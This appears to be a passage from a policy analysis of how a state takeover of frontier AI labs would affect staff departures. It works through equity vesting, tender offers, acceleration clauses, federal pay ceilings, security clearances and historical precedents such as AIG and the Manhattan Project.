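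A shortage of computing power may slow people who leave more than any of these laws. A team can resign in two weeks, but chip orders can take months or years to arrive, and the government could lengthen the wait by pressing suppliers to serve other customers first. The delay favors established rivals over start-ups. Under a universal threshold, those rivals are also the most likely to face a takeover next.

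### Would the move make AI less safe?

The danger is greatest when the new employer has as much computing power as the old one and less supervision. A law that named one company could easily send people to such an employer. If 100 of the company's researchers moved to a frontier rival the law didn't name, they could continue the same work at the same scale, outside the state's control. The rival would also catch up sooner, and the smaller lead would make it harder for the original lab to delay a model for safety tests.

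Under a universal threshold, more people might go to start-ups, which is probably safer in the short run because a lack of computing power would limit what they could build. Moves abroad or to makers of open-weight models would be more worrying, since the government that set the threshold could not inspect a foreign lab or recall weights that people had already downloaded. Even a few researchers could matter there if they brought a method the lab lacked.

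Some moves could improve safety. A researcher who knew how to test models for dangerous abilities would make more difference at a lab with no such tests than at one with a large testing team. But her former lab would lose her knowledge. At PDVSA, disabling injuries rose from 1.8 per million hours worked in 2002 to 6.2 in 2012, according to a Venezuelan research group that The Economist cited. The loss of experienced staff may have contributed, though poor maintenance and mismanagement could also explain the rise.

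A state could reduce the risk by requiring safety tests and incident reports from all domestic developers, including those well below the takeover threshold. Researchers who moved to a domestic rival would still work under supervision. The rules would not cover labs abroad, and heavy requirements would give people another reason to go there.

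## How could pay and vesting be redesigned?

A lab can change when and how it pays its staff so that they would lose less in a takeover. OpenAI and its rivals have already made several such changes to compete for researchers, without any takeover in mind.

### What labs already do to compete

OpenAI used to make new hires wait twelve months before any of their equity vested. It cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the change should encourage new employees to take risks without worrying about losing their jobs before they received any shares (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says*). xAI had made a similar change in the summer of 2025.

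Suppose a $2 million grant vests monthly over four years, and the state takes over after eleven months and cancels everything unvested. With a one-year cliff, the employee gets nothing. Without the cliff, she keeps about $458,000, but she could also resign that month with the same amount. In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025), Peter Walker of Carta, a company that manages start-up equity, infers that OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk of early resignations because it worried more about missing top talent than about someone leaving after six months with a lot of money.

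In August 2025 OpenAI also awarded special bonuses to about 1,000 people, roughly a third of its staff. Top researchers were to get several million dollars each and engineers hundreds of thousands, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*. OpenAI pays the bonuses quarterly over two years, and staff can choose stock, cash or a mix, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI offers special bonuses to retain AI talent* (2025). Staff would keep any cash they had already received if the state took over. But after a year, a researcher with a $4 million bonus has $2 million left to lose by leaving, compared with $3 million under a four-year grant of the same size. The last payments are due around the summer of 2027, after which the bonus will no longer give staff a reason to stay.

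Tender offers are the largest of these measures. By June 2026, OpenAI had run at least eight share sales in five years, paying its employees more than $9 billion, according to Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*. In August it bought back about $7 billion more, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. More than 600 current and former employees took part in a $6.6 billion sale in October 2025, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 received about a third of the money. Recent hires could not take part, because sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years.

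Tender offers can help a lab keep people. Wilson notes that employees of private companies may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it, and regular tender offers remove that reason to move to a listed company. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) treats the tender offer as a form of pay, since the company controls who can sell, how much and when. (Smalera works for Augment, which has a business interest in private share sales.) But a sale also gives staff the savings to leave, and because OpenAI let former employees sell too, nobody had to stay to take part. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

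Tender offers also depend on staff wanting to sell. Smalera reports that Anthropic's tender offer in April 2026 attracted fewer sellers than it had room for because employees preferred to keep their shares. The share price had more than tripled by November. Employees who expected a takeover on bad terms would probably have sold more.

Whoever buys the shares takes on the risk of a takeover. In October 2025 outside investors bought them. In August 2026 OpenAI bought the shares itself, so the remaining owners, including staff who hadn't sold, owned a company with $7 billion less cash. If a takeover looked close, outside investors would offer much less, and a lab might have to use its own money again. The government could then accuse the lab of emptying its accounts before the takeover.

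### One grant under eight sets of terms

Suppose the employee with the $2 million grant has no cliff, and the state takes over after 18 months. By then $750,000 has vested, leaving $1.25 million unvested. The share price stays flat, and the state pays the market price for vested shares. Without special terms, it pays nothing for unvested awards, as American law would probably allow. The table shows how much of the grant she ends up with if everyone keeps to the terms.

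| Terms | Leaves at once | Stays to month 48 | Dismissed after the takeover | Who pays for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No special terms | $0.75m | $0.75m | $0.75m | Nobody |
| Front-loaded vesting: 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% a year | $1.10m | $1.10m | $1.10m | The lab's other shareholders |
| Half the grant in cash, on the same schedule | $0.75m | $1.375m | $0.75m | The lab |
| Single-trigger acceleration | $2.00m | $2.00m | $2.00m | The state or other shareholders |
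| Double-trigger acceleration, if her award survives | $0.75m | $2.00m | $2.00m | The state or other shareholders |
| Conversion to cash, paid on the old schedule | $0.75m | $2.00m | $0.75m | The state |
| Retention fund of $500,000 | $0.75m | $1.25m | $1.25m | The lab or the state, in advance |
| Fixed formula: half the value of unvested awards, paid at once | $1.375m | $1.375m | $1.375m | The state |

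Front-loaded vesting gives her $350,000 more by month 18 than even vesting would. This costs the lab even if no takeover comes, because people who leave early take more shares with them. Her equity pay also drops from $800,000 in the first year to $200,000 in the fourth, so the lab would need new grants to keep her. It could instead grant $500,000 at the start of each year, to vest within that year, which would leave her with only $250,000 unvested at month 18. But the lab would set the size of each grant at the current share price, so she would miss the gains she would make on a four-year grant if the price rose after the first day, and at a fast-growing lab those gains are large.

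Shorter vesting can also change how managers run a company. *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (Ladika and Sautner, 2019) studied companies that let options vest early because of the 2004 accounting change. Chief executives at these companies then cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and later sold more of their shares. A lab's leaders might similarly favor the next product over slower research. An ordinary researcher has much less influence over the share price, so this is mainly a reason not to front-load executives' grants.

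Cash keeps its value whatever happens to the shares. After the takeover, the remaining $625,000 of cash in the example still gives the employee a reason to stay, as long as the new managers keep paying it. But the lab has to find the money beforehand. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, according to Nusca. Replacing half of it would have taken another $3 billion in cash that year, when the company was already losing money. A cautious employee would accept less cash than the face value of her shares, which lowers the cost of the switch, but an optimistic one might go to a rival that still offered shares.

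Single-trigger acceleration pays out her whole grant on the day of the takeover. Before that day it gives her a strong reason to stay, because she has to be employed to collect $1.25 million. Afterwards she has no unvested equity to lose by leaving.

Double-trigger acceleration does not reward an employee for resigning, but it only works if she still has an award after the takeover. If the state buys every share and cancels unvested units, she has no units left to accelerate if she then loses her job. Double-trigger terms therefore need a clause that preserves the award in some form.

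Conversion does this by replacing each unvested unit with a fixed sum, paid on the date the unit would have vested. She would get about $41,700 a month for 30 months. The state could pay this out of its yearly budgets and would save the remaining payments whenever someone resigned. If the state adds double-trigger protection, she gets the full $2 million whether she stays or loses her job through no fault of her own. She no longer gains if the lab does well, though, so conversion suits people who joined for a steady income better than people who joined for the upside.

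Under a retention fund, the lab or the state sets money aside before the takeover and pays it to staff afterwards. The fund in the table pays $250,000 after one year and $250,000 after two, and also pays anyone dismissed without cause. The main advantage is that staff don't have to rely on a future budget, because the money is already set aside. If the lab provides the money, it can't spend it on computing power in the meantime, but it can take the money back if no takeover happens.

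A formula fixed in advance determines how much an award is worth, but not when the employee receives it. The law might value shares at their price on the day it passed, plus 12% for each year since. That would avoid disputes over valuation, but staff could still get far less than their shares are worth. In the earlier three-outcome example, they would get only 1.57 times the original value if the lab had become worth five times as much. Shareholders would lose 44% of the average value of their shares, compared with 52% if the state paid the original price. A formula based on revenue would follow the lab's success more closely, though managers could then put revenue ahead of everything else as the threshold approached.

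### Holding people before and after

The employee stands to lose $1.25 million of unvested equity. Part of it can be paid if they are still employed on the day of the takeover, and part only if they keep working afterwards. Paying more on the day leaves less money to encourage them to stay.

Conversion seems to avoid this, since she has the same amount to lose before and after. That is true if she is willing to work for the state. Call the amount she gets on the day A, the amount she gets for staying to month 48 B, and the chance that she would stay that long p. Just before the takeover, she expects to recover:

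A + p × B

If she is certain she would resign under state control, conversion is worth nothing to her, and she has the same reason to leave early as someone without any protection. The table compares conversion with single-trigger acceleration and with a split that pays her $450,000 on the day and the other $800,000 on the old schedule.

| Terms | Expected recovery if sure to stay | If she has an even chance of staying | If sure to resign | Left to lose the day after |
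| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversion | $1.25m | $0.63m | $0 | $1.25m |
| Split | $1.25m | $0.85m | $0.45m | $0.80m |
| Single-trigger acceleration | $1.25m | $1.25m | $1.25m | $0 |

The $450,000 is 36% of her unvested equity. When the risk of a takeover was 20% a year, the engineer in the earlier example needed to recover roughly that fraction to turn down a rival's expiring offer. So a split like this might keep even the people who were determined to leave, at least until the takeover.

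Afterwards, an employee who stayed would earn $26,700 a month from the old grant instead of $41,700. A rival's offer that was slightly worse than her pay before the takeover would now be better. The state would have to add $15,000 a month to restore her pay, or $450,000 over the remaining 30 months. The state can retain people both before and after the threshold, but it has to pay part of the cost twice.

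The right amount to pay on the day of a takeover therefore depends on how many employees would refuse to work for the state. A lab could ask them, but they would have reason to exaggerate their reluctance to stay. It could also offer a choice between, say, 36% at once and 100% on the old schedule. Employees who expected to stay would tend to choose the schedule, so the lab would avoid paying them early unnecessarily. The government could also use employees' choices to estimate in advance how many researchers it was likely to lose.

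The best evidence on what happens after acceleration comes from Jochem and colleagues, who found that executives' departures rose sharply. Acceleration brought vesting forward by 19 months on average, and departures rose most among those who would otherwise have waited longest. In the month-18 example, single-trigger acceleration makes a similar change, bringing the average unvested dollar forward by about 15 months. Companies that lost people after acceleration paid their new chief executives 32% more, relative to accelerating companies that had lost nobody. The exact numbers shouldn't be expected to hold for researchers, because the study covered executives who didn't face a change of owner. But researchers with nothing left to vest and a new boss they didn't choose seem unlikely to be more patient.

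A state may only need researchers to stay for a year or two, to explain how the lab's systems work and to train their successors. Aldatmaz and colleagues suggest that merely delaying departures can be worthwhile when a company especially needs its staff. A retention fund would delay departures, but if it paid in two lump sums, many people would leave just after each payment, as option holders do after a vesting date. Monthly payments would spread the departures out.

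### How buyers treat unvested equity in ordinary mergers

Companies that acquire others face the same choices, and they usually pay for awards that have value. *Will I Get Paid?* (Babenko, Du and Tserlukevich, 2019) covers the treatment of employee stock options in 1,245 acquisitions of listed American companies between 2006 and 2014. When the shares were worth more than the exercise price of unvested options, buyers paid out the difference in 70.2% of deals, kept the options in place or replaced them with their own in 22.1%, and canceled them without payment in only 3.6%.

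Buyers treated options without a gain much worse, canceling the unvested ones in 76% of the deals. If a threshold law pushed a lab's share price below the exercise price of recent hires' options, a state that followed normal merger practice would pay them nothing for those options, so RSUs would be safer for them.

Even the better treatment costs employees money, because someone who gets today's gain in cash loses the chance to profit if the shares rise further. On average, the deals reduced the value of staff options by 38.4%, using the standard Black-Scholes estimate. This may overstate the loss to a cautious employee, who would probably have exercised early anyway. Halving the assumed life of the options lowers the estimated loss to 32.6%.

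Staff can't count on other shareholders to defend them. Babenko and colleagues found that the acquired company's shareholders received a higher price in deals where employees lost more. In a survey they also used, employees with many unvested options were less willing to sell their company at 50% above the market price. That reluctance gives the buyer in a negotiated merger some reason to treat employees well. A government that can compel the sale doesn't need employees' votes, though it still needs their work.

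Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs AI chips, came closer to what a state would want, because about 90% of Groq's employees were due to move to Nvidia. Axios reported in December 2025 that they would receive cash for their vested shares. Their unvested shares would convert, at a $20 billion valuation of Groq, into Nvidia stock that vests on a schedule. About 50 people, presumably those with the most bargaining power, would have their vesting fully accelerated and their whole packages paid in cash. Employees with less than a year's service would have their cliff dropped, whether or not they moved. A state has no shares to offer, so it would have to use cash or government bonds.

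Good financial terms might prevent only some of the departures after a state takeover, because lab staff, like workers whose start-up is bought, wouldn't have chosen their new employer. Somers reports in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* that Daniel Kim, a researcher at MIT, found that 33% of workers who joined a company through the purchase of their start-up left within a year, compared with 12% of ordinary hires with similar skills and experience. At a lab with 5,000 employees, that difference would be about 1,050 people.

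### Would a takeover count as a change of control?

An acceleration clause is useless if the takeover doesn't trigger it. Equity plans typically define a change of control as a buyer gaining more than half the votes, a merger, or a sale of nearly all the company's assets. Some also include the replacement of most of the board without the old directors' approval. Many plans borrow their definition of a buyer from federal securities law, which treats a government as a "person", so a government's purchase of the whole company or a majority stake would probably count.

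Other forms of takeover are less certain to meet the usual definition. If the state seizes a lab's model weights and data centers, a court might not consider that a sale. If it appoints a manager but leaves the shares and directors in place, the definition isn't met. At Anthropic, each continuing founder has one vote in the company that holds the Class F share, according to Financial Express. A government that took that share would meet a test based on votes, but it could gain the same power without acquiring the share if it controlled four of the seven founders' votes in that company.

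Plans also differ in their terms for a takeover. Of 105 plans that Babenko and colleagues examined, 26.7% provided for single-trigger acceleration and 21.9% for double-trigger. Another 31.4% accelerated vesting if the buyer didn't take over the options. Boards had discretion to adjust or cancel awards in 61.9% of the plans, and after a takeover, directors chosen by the state might hold that discretion. Employees could still sue over vague wording and might win. A Delaware court ruled in 2007 that it would not read unclear language against the option holders in a dispute that began with AT&T's purchase of the cable company MediaOne in 2000.

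At private labs, the definition can affect even equity for which an employee has already worked the required time. RSUs at private companies often vest only if the company is also listed or sold. If a takeover didn't count as a sale, an employee who had worked for 18 months might own none of the $750,000 in shares that she receives in the example.

A lab could fix most of this now by adding a clause to its grants that covers state takeovers, defined as any government act that gives officials the power to direct the company. The clause would cost nothing unless a takeover happened. But it would bind only the lab, and a takeover law could override it, much as Freddie Mac's regulator overrode Piszel's contract.

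### The tax on large payments

Section 280G of the US tax code discourages very large payments to senior people when a company changes hands. It applies if the payments are at least three times the person's average yearly taxable pay from the company over the previous five years, or since she joined if that was more recent. She then owes an extra 20% tax on everything above one times the average, and the company can't deduct that excess from its profits.

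This rule would not affect most engineers. It covers officers, people who own more than 1% of the company, and the best-paid 1% of employees, up to 250 people. At a company of Anthropic's size, the last group is 53 people. For awards that vest with time, only part of an accelerated payment counts. That part is the value of getting the money early, plus 1% of the payment for each month of work the employee no longer has to do. At an interest rate of 5%, the $1.25 million in the example counts as about $270,000, which is less than most senior researchers earn in a year.

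The rule can cost early executives a lot. An executive might have taxable pay averaging $400,000, because she has never exercised her options, and $60 million in unvested awards that vest evenly over 30 months. If the awards all vest at once, about $13 million counts under the rule, and she owes roughly $2.5 million in extra tax. The lab could reimburse her, but it would have to pay her more than $8 million because the reimbursement would itself be taxable.

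Awards made within a year before the takeover normally count in full, so emergency retention grants near a threshold are especially awkward. Reasonable pay for work done after the takeover doesn't count. The tax therefore falls mainly on accelerated vesting, and largely doesn't apply to conversion and retention funds. A private company can also avoid the tax if holders of more than 75% of the votes approve the payments. OpenAI could use that exemption until it lists, but Anthropic no longer can. Congress could remove the problem with a sentence in the takeover law.

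### The size of the bill

Protecting unvested awards at a large lab would be expensive. Anthropic's were worth roughly $140 billion at the offer price. That was about 9% of the company's value, which Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* puts at around $1.5 trillion with all options and units included. If the state paid a fixed sum for the whole company, vesting all these awards immediately would reduce every other holder's payout by about 9%. If it paid a fixed price per share, taxpayers would pay the $140 billion.

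That comes to about $26 million per employee, which would be hard to defend in Congress. A limit of $5 million each would reduce the cost to at most $26.5 billion. But the limit would affect many of the executives and early researchers whom the state most wanted to keep. Some of them might have less to lose by leaving than a colleague hired two years later.

A lab that wanted to protect its staff without the state's help could issue them more shares before the takeover, at its other shareholders' expense. Investors would resist large awards unless they believed that mass resignations would cost them more.

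### Would a later government honor the terms?

A 30-month payment schedule always runs through at least one congressional election. The longer the state takes to pay, the more chances politicians have to change their minds, and public anger at AIG's bonuses in 2009 suggests they might do so quickly. Single-trigger acceleration avoids most of that risk because the money arrives at once. An employee who doubts the government will pay therefore has a reason to prefer single-trigger acceleration, even if she is happy to stay.

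A promise to staff is more secure in a signed contract than in an ordinary statute, which a later Congress can usually repeal. In the 1980s, federal regulators let investors who took over failing savings banks count an accounting asset towards the capital they were required to hold, and Congress later changed the rules. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts with the investors and was liable for damages. Lab employees with a similar contract could sue, but they might wait years for the money, and a payout wouldn't bring back staff the state had already lost.

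The government could make the payments safer by handing the full amount to an independent trustee on the day of the takeover. In the month-18 example, the trustee would hold $1.25 million for the employee, pay her about $41,700 a month while she stayed, and give her the rest if the state dismissed her without cause. If she resigned, the remainder would go back to the state. A later government could still try to seize the fund, but because the money would be set aside for named people, they would have a much stronger claim for compensation than holders of unvested units. However, the government would have to find all the money at the start, in the same month that it pays for the lab.

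## Could the state keep the staff after a takeover?

A state that took over a lab would have to decide who employed the staff, because the federal government can't pay its own employees close to what labs pay. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) lists a top rate of $228,000 a year for senior scientists. The engineer earns $400,000 a year in salary and, at $50 a share, $600,000 in vesting stock. The federal rate would cut her total pay by 77%. Even if she had already written off her equity, she would take a 43% cut in salary.

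### Federal pay and special hiring rules

Most civil servants have a lower pay cap of $197,200, which also applies in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026). Even a cabinet secretary's official salary is $253,100, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). Bonuses can't close the gap, because a senior scientist's total pay for the year can't exceed the Vice President's salary, which is a little under $300,000, according to the 2026 pay notice in the Federal Register.

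Congress has let some agencies pay more for scarce skills. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security launched a separate pay system for cybersecurity specialists, with a top rate of $332,100 in exceptional cases. That is only a third of what the engineer earns.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, pays on a similar scale. Its 2025 job advertisements listed most technical offers at £65,000 to £145,000 (about $190,000), plus a generous pension. It has still hired senior people from the labs, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But these people chose government work, which a takeover would impose on everyone at the lab.

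The pay ceilings come from law and politics more than from a shortage of money. Paying 5,300 people $1 million a year each would cost $5.3 billion, about what the Pentagon spends in two days.

Special hiring rules would help a state borrow a few experts but not absorb a whole lab. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines three that agencies could use in an AI emergency. One lets an agency borrow people from universities and nonprofits, which can keep paying their salaries, but it excludes for-profit companies, even public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. Another covers experts and consultants from any employer, but they can't do work that the agency's regular staff already do. The third, Schedule A, allows a wider range of work, but the agency can't share salary costs with another employer. These routes are supposed to be quick, but they usually take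 three to six months.

Staff who became federal employees would also face conflict-of-interest rules, which generally stop officials from working on matters that affect their investments. The Institute for Law & AI points out that many AI experts hold stock options or RSUs. An Anthropic researcher who had kept shares from an earlier job at OpenAI might have to sell them before working on anything that affected OpenAI.

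### Ways around the ceilings

The simplest way to avoid the federal pay scale is to buy the company and keep it as the employer. The government did this at AIG, and it also left Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as employers when it took control of them. Even some corporations that the government has always owned can pay far more than an ordinary agency. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was paying its chief executive about $8 million a year in 2020. President Trump called the salary ridiculous and removed the chairman and another director, mainly for outsourcing technology jobs to foreign workers, but the chief executive kept his job.

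Alternatively, the government can own a laboratory and pay a contractor to run it. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, the staff work for Triad National Security, a company owned by two university systems and the research organization Battelle. Triad doesn't have to follow the civil service pay scale, but federal rules limit how much of each salary the government will reimburse. The general limit for contractors was about $671,000 a year in 2025, so a contractor that matched the engineer's $1 million would have to cover the other $329,000 itself. But the law allows exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills the government could not otherwise get, so a determined administration could probably match what AI labs pay.

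| Arrangement | Highest yearly pay | Share of the engineer's $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute, most 2025 offers | About $190,000 | 19% |
| Senior federal scientist | $228,000 | 23% |
| Homeland Security cyber specialist, 2021 | $332,100 | 33% |
| Contractor-run laboratory, usual reimbursement | About $671,000 | 67% |
| Company under state control | No general limit | Up to 100% |

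A contractor-run laboratory also needs capable people in government. Contractors can't make decisions that the law reserves for officials, and for sensitive work the agency must have enough expertise of its own to check their advice, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Choosing a contractor can take up to two years, so the old company would probably have to keep employing the staff in the meantime.

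Neither a contractor like Triad nor a company that the state owns outright has shares for staff to profit from, so neither arrangement replaces the chance of a large gain. The state could convert unvested awards into cash, but any new pay would also have to be in cash.

### Pay under state control after 2008

AIG is the best-known example of a state-controlled company paying people to stay. In early 2008 it promised retention payments to staff at its financial products unit, whose trades later brought the company close to collapse. By the time about $165 million of these payments fell due in March 2009, the government owned nearly 80% of AIG. Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, found that 73 people had received at least $1 million each and that 11 of them had already left.

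Within days the House of Representatives voted 328 to 93 to tax such bonuses at 90%. The Senate never passed the bill, but under pressure AIG's chief executive asked people who had received more than $100,000 to return at least half. Staff pledged to give back about $45 million but had returned only $19 million by the autumn. One executive, Jake DeSantis, resigned in an open letter in The New York Times. He said he had worked for a salary of $1 a year in return for the promised payment and had played no part in the trades that ruined the company. In early 2010 most of the remaining staff agreed to take 10% to 20% less than the company owed them in the next round of bonuses, in return for earlier payment.

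AIG's payments averaged about $400,000 across some 400 people. Honoring the unvested awards at Anthropic would cost an average of $26 million per employee, about 65 times as much. Lab staff would have a better case for being paid, since their company would have succeeded, but voters might not care much about that.

The pay limits on rescued banks had more mixed results. In February 2009 Congress restricted bonuses for top employees at companies that had taken rescue money. Ten large banks escaped the limits that June by repaying $68 billion. Most of the executives whose pay Kenneth Feinberg cut were still in place a few months later.

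Feinberg replaced much of employees' cash pay with shares that they owned immediately but couldn't sell for several years. This tied their pay to the company's recovery, but they would forfeit nothing by leaving. A state that wanted to keep researchers would need to make later payments depend on continued work.

The pay limits also loosened over time. By 2012 the Treasury was approving pay packages of at least $3 million for more than half of the 69 top employees still subject to the limits at AIG, General Motors and Ally Financial. The rescue program's inspector general criticized the Treasury for accepting the companies' arguments about keeping staff.

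A pay cut can trigger the payments that a state hoped to avoid. Anastasia Kelly, AIG's general counsel, resigned at the end of 2009 because of the new pay limits, and her terms let her claim severance after a large enough pay cut. Double-trigger acceleration often works the same way. If the state cut the engineer's salary to $228,000, she could argue that her job had become materially worse, resign and claim her unvested award.

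The state repeatedly changed its policy on executive pay at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their regulator first approved pay of up to about $6 million a year for each chief executive. After reports in 2011 that ten executives had received nearly $13 million in bonuses, Edward DeMarco, the acting head of the regulator, told Congress that the companies needed people who could manage some $5 trillion of mortgages. Congress banned the bonuses anyway, and the next chief executives each earned $600,000. In 2015 the regulator allowed up to $4 million, arguing that this would help the companies keep their chief executives and plan for successors. Congress reversed the decision within months.

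The companies then got around the cap by giving some of the chief executive's duties to a president, who could earn more than $3 million. The regulator's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the regulator had approved arrangements that circumvented the limit set by Congress.

Turnover at these companies didn't follow pay very closely. David Moffett, whom the government chose to run Freddie Mac in September 2008, resigned after six months, reportedly in frustration at the regulator's control. The low cap came three years later. Timothy Mayopoulos then ran Fannie Mae for about six years on $600,000 a year, and Donald Layton ran Freddie Mac for about seven. Layton could afford to work for less after a long career at JPMorgan Chase. A lab's richest researchers could too, but they would have to want the job. The cap is also little evidence of how less wealthy staff would have reacted to similar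 cuts.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project shows that a government can recruit top scientists quickly without large salaries. The University of California employed the civilian scientists at Los Alamos from 1943. Their pay was roughly based on their previous earnings, so scientists from industry often made more than professors doing similar work. The army also assigned about 1,800 soldiers with technical training to the laboratory, on military pay.

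Recruits had some bargaining power, and they used it to negotiate who would control the laboratory rather than how much they would earn. The army had planned to make the scientists officers. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two leading physicists, objected that military discipline would ruin the research. Bacher joined on the condition that he would automatically resign if the laboratory became military. The plan was dropped, and the scientists remained civilians.

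Wartime conditions were much of the reason scientists stayed on the Manhattan Project. Many feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Young men who left risked being drafted, and most other employers who wanted physicists were also doing war work. Nobody had to give up millions of dollars in shares to work on it. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb program, but hardly anyone followed. After Japan surrendered, most of the leading scientists returned to universities within months.

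A takeover after a foreign attack or a Chinese breakthrough might create some of the same urgency. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists a geopolitical shock as one of four events that could push Washington toward tighter control. But unless the state took over every lab, rivals would still bid for the staff. Some researchers would also object to the work. Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reports that at least two senior OpenAI employees resigned in early 2026, citing values and principles, after the company agreed to deploy its models in classified settings.

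### Clearances and foreign staff

Security clearance requirements could remove more researchers than low pay would. In the United States, normally only citizens can get a clearance. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive material can take more than a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Rules on past drug use may also exclude or discourage some people, particularly in Silicon Valley.

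Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 350 of whom are not citizens. If all the research required a clearance open only to citizens, and a tenth of the citizens failed or refused the checks, only 585 researchers could continue, even if nobody resigned in protest.

The 350 is a guess, because the labs don't publish their employees' nationalities. Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad, according to Center for Security and Emerging Technology figures cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. But that group includes naturalized citizens and Americans who went to foreign universities. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants, and seven had been born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). Some of them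 may also have become citizens.

Visa records give a much lower number. The government approved 219 H-1B workers for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Even if all of them still worked there, they would make up about 4% of its staff. But this count misses most foreign staff because it leaves out permanent residents and people with other visas, who can't normally get a clearance either. The true share of foreign nationals is probably well above 4% and below 70%.

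A state could make exceptions for foreign staff. American rules allow a few non-citizens with rare skills limited access to classified material, and Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942. But the British team at Los Alamos included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. A case like that might make officials reluctant to grant many exceptions.

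Just Security recommends technology control plans, a less drastic measure that defense contractors and chipmakers already use. Such a plan sets out who can see which information and how closely each person is screened, based on the damage they could do. Most employees would need only basic checks. Those who test whether unreleased models could help with weapons would face closer scrutiny, and the few who could copy model weights would face the closest. Chinese nationals would still often need individual licenses, and some work would be closed to them. But a lab could keep most of its foreign researchers if the state did not classify everything.

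### The June 2026 order

A brief US order in June 2026 showed how quickly the government can cut foreign staff off from their own lab's models. Anthropic received instructions at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign staff, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it applied even to those working in the United States.

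On June 26 the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for certain trusted organizations and for "Anthropic’s foreign national employees", according to a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The letter did not offer the same exemption for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Foreign employees therefore went two weeks without authorized access to Mythos 5 and 18 days without authorized access to Fable 5.

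In return for the US lifting export controls on its Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in them and work with the government on future releases, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A wider ban is still possible. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had considered barring foreign employees at all American labs from frontier models. Companies objected, and an executive order that month did not include the idea.

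The episode lasted less than three weeks and staff had reason to expect a settlement, so it can't show how many people a permanent ban would drive away. Nearly a week after the order, many still had little idea why the government had issued it, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*. A longer ban would stop a foreign researcher from studying the lab's best models or using them in her other work, and she might then leave even if her salary and unvested shares were safe.

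The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown says it was the first time the department had treated access to a model as an export, and a customer has challenged the order in court. After a takeover, the state could restrict access as the lab's owner, so it might not need export law.

Immigration rules could also make it harder for foreign staff to leave. The administration has proposed ending the 60-day grace period for foreign workers who lose their jobs, according to Rahman. Without it, a researcher on an H-1B visa would need to line up a new employer before resigning. The state would then control both her employer and her permission to stay in the country. That might keep her in the job, but jhallard points out that a government can't force researchers to do their best work. This control would also give foreign graduates a reason to avoid the lab, and non-citizens earn most American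 doctorates in AI-related fields, according to Lawfare.

### Could the state wait until staff matter less?

If AI comes to do most of a lab's research, the state could delay a takeover until resignations would no longer do much harm. jhallard calls this "nationalization by patience" and thinks it is perhaps the most likely outcome in the long run. When the state did take over, it would mainly have to control a few executives.

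By the end of 2026, AI was writing most new code at the leading labs and doing more of the research. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic published an essay in June arguing that models were getting closer to improving themselves without human help. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose by about 371% in a year. That increase is weak evidence of automated research, though, because revenue also depends on demand and the company's computing power.

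The labs' hiring suggests that people are still scarce. Anthropic was still growing fast in 2026. Its certified applications for H-1B workers rose from 10 in the second quarter of 2025 to 59 a year later, while OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63, according to Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026). In March 2026, researchers with competing offers could get packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, Mint reported. Labs that expected to need few researchers soon would have little reason to offer so much, unless they thought the next year or two would decide who won.

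Automation could also make the remaining researchers more powerful. Suppose 200 researchers each run one project worth $5 million a year, so a resignation puts $5 million at risk. AI then takes over nine tenths of the work, so one person can run ten projects. If the lab has computing power for only 200 projects, it needs 20 researchers, and losing one puts $50 million at risk.

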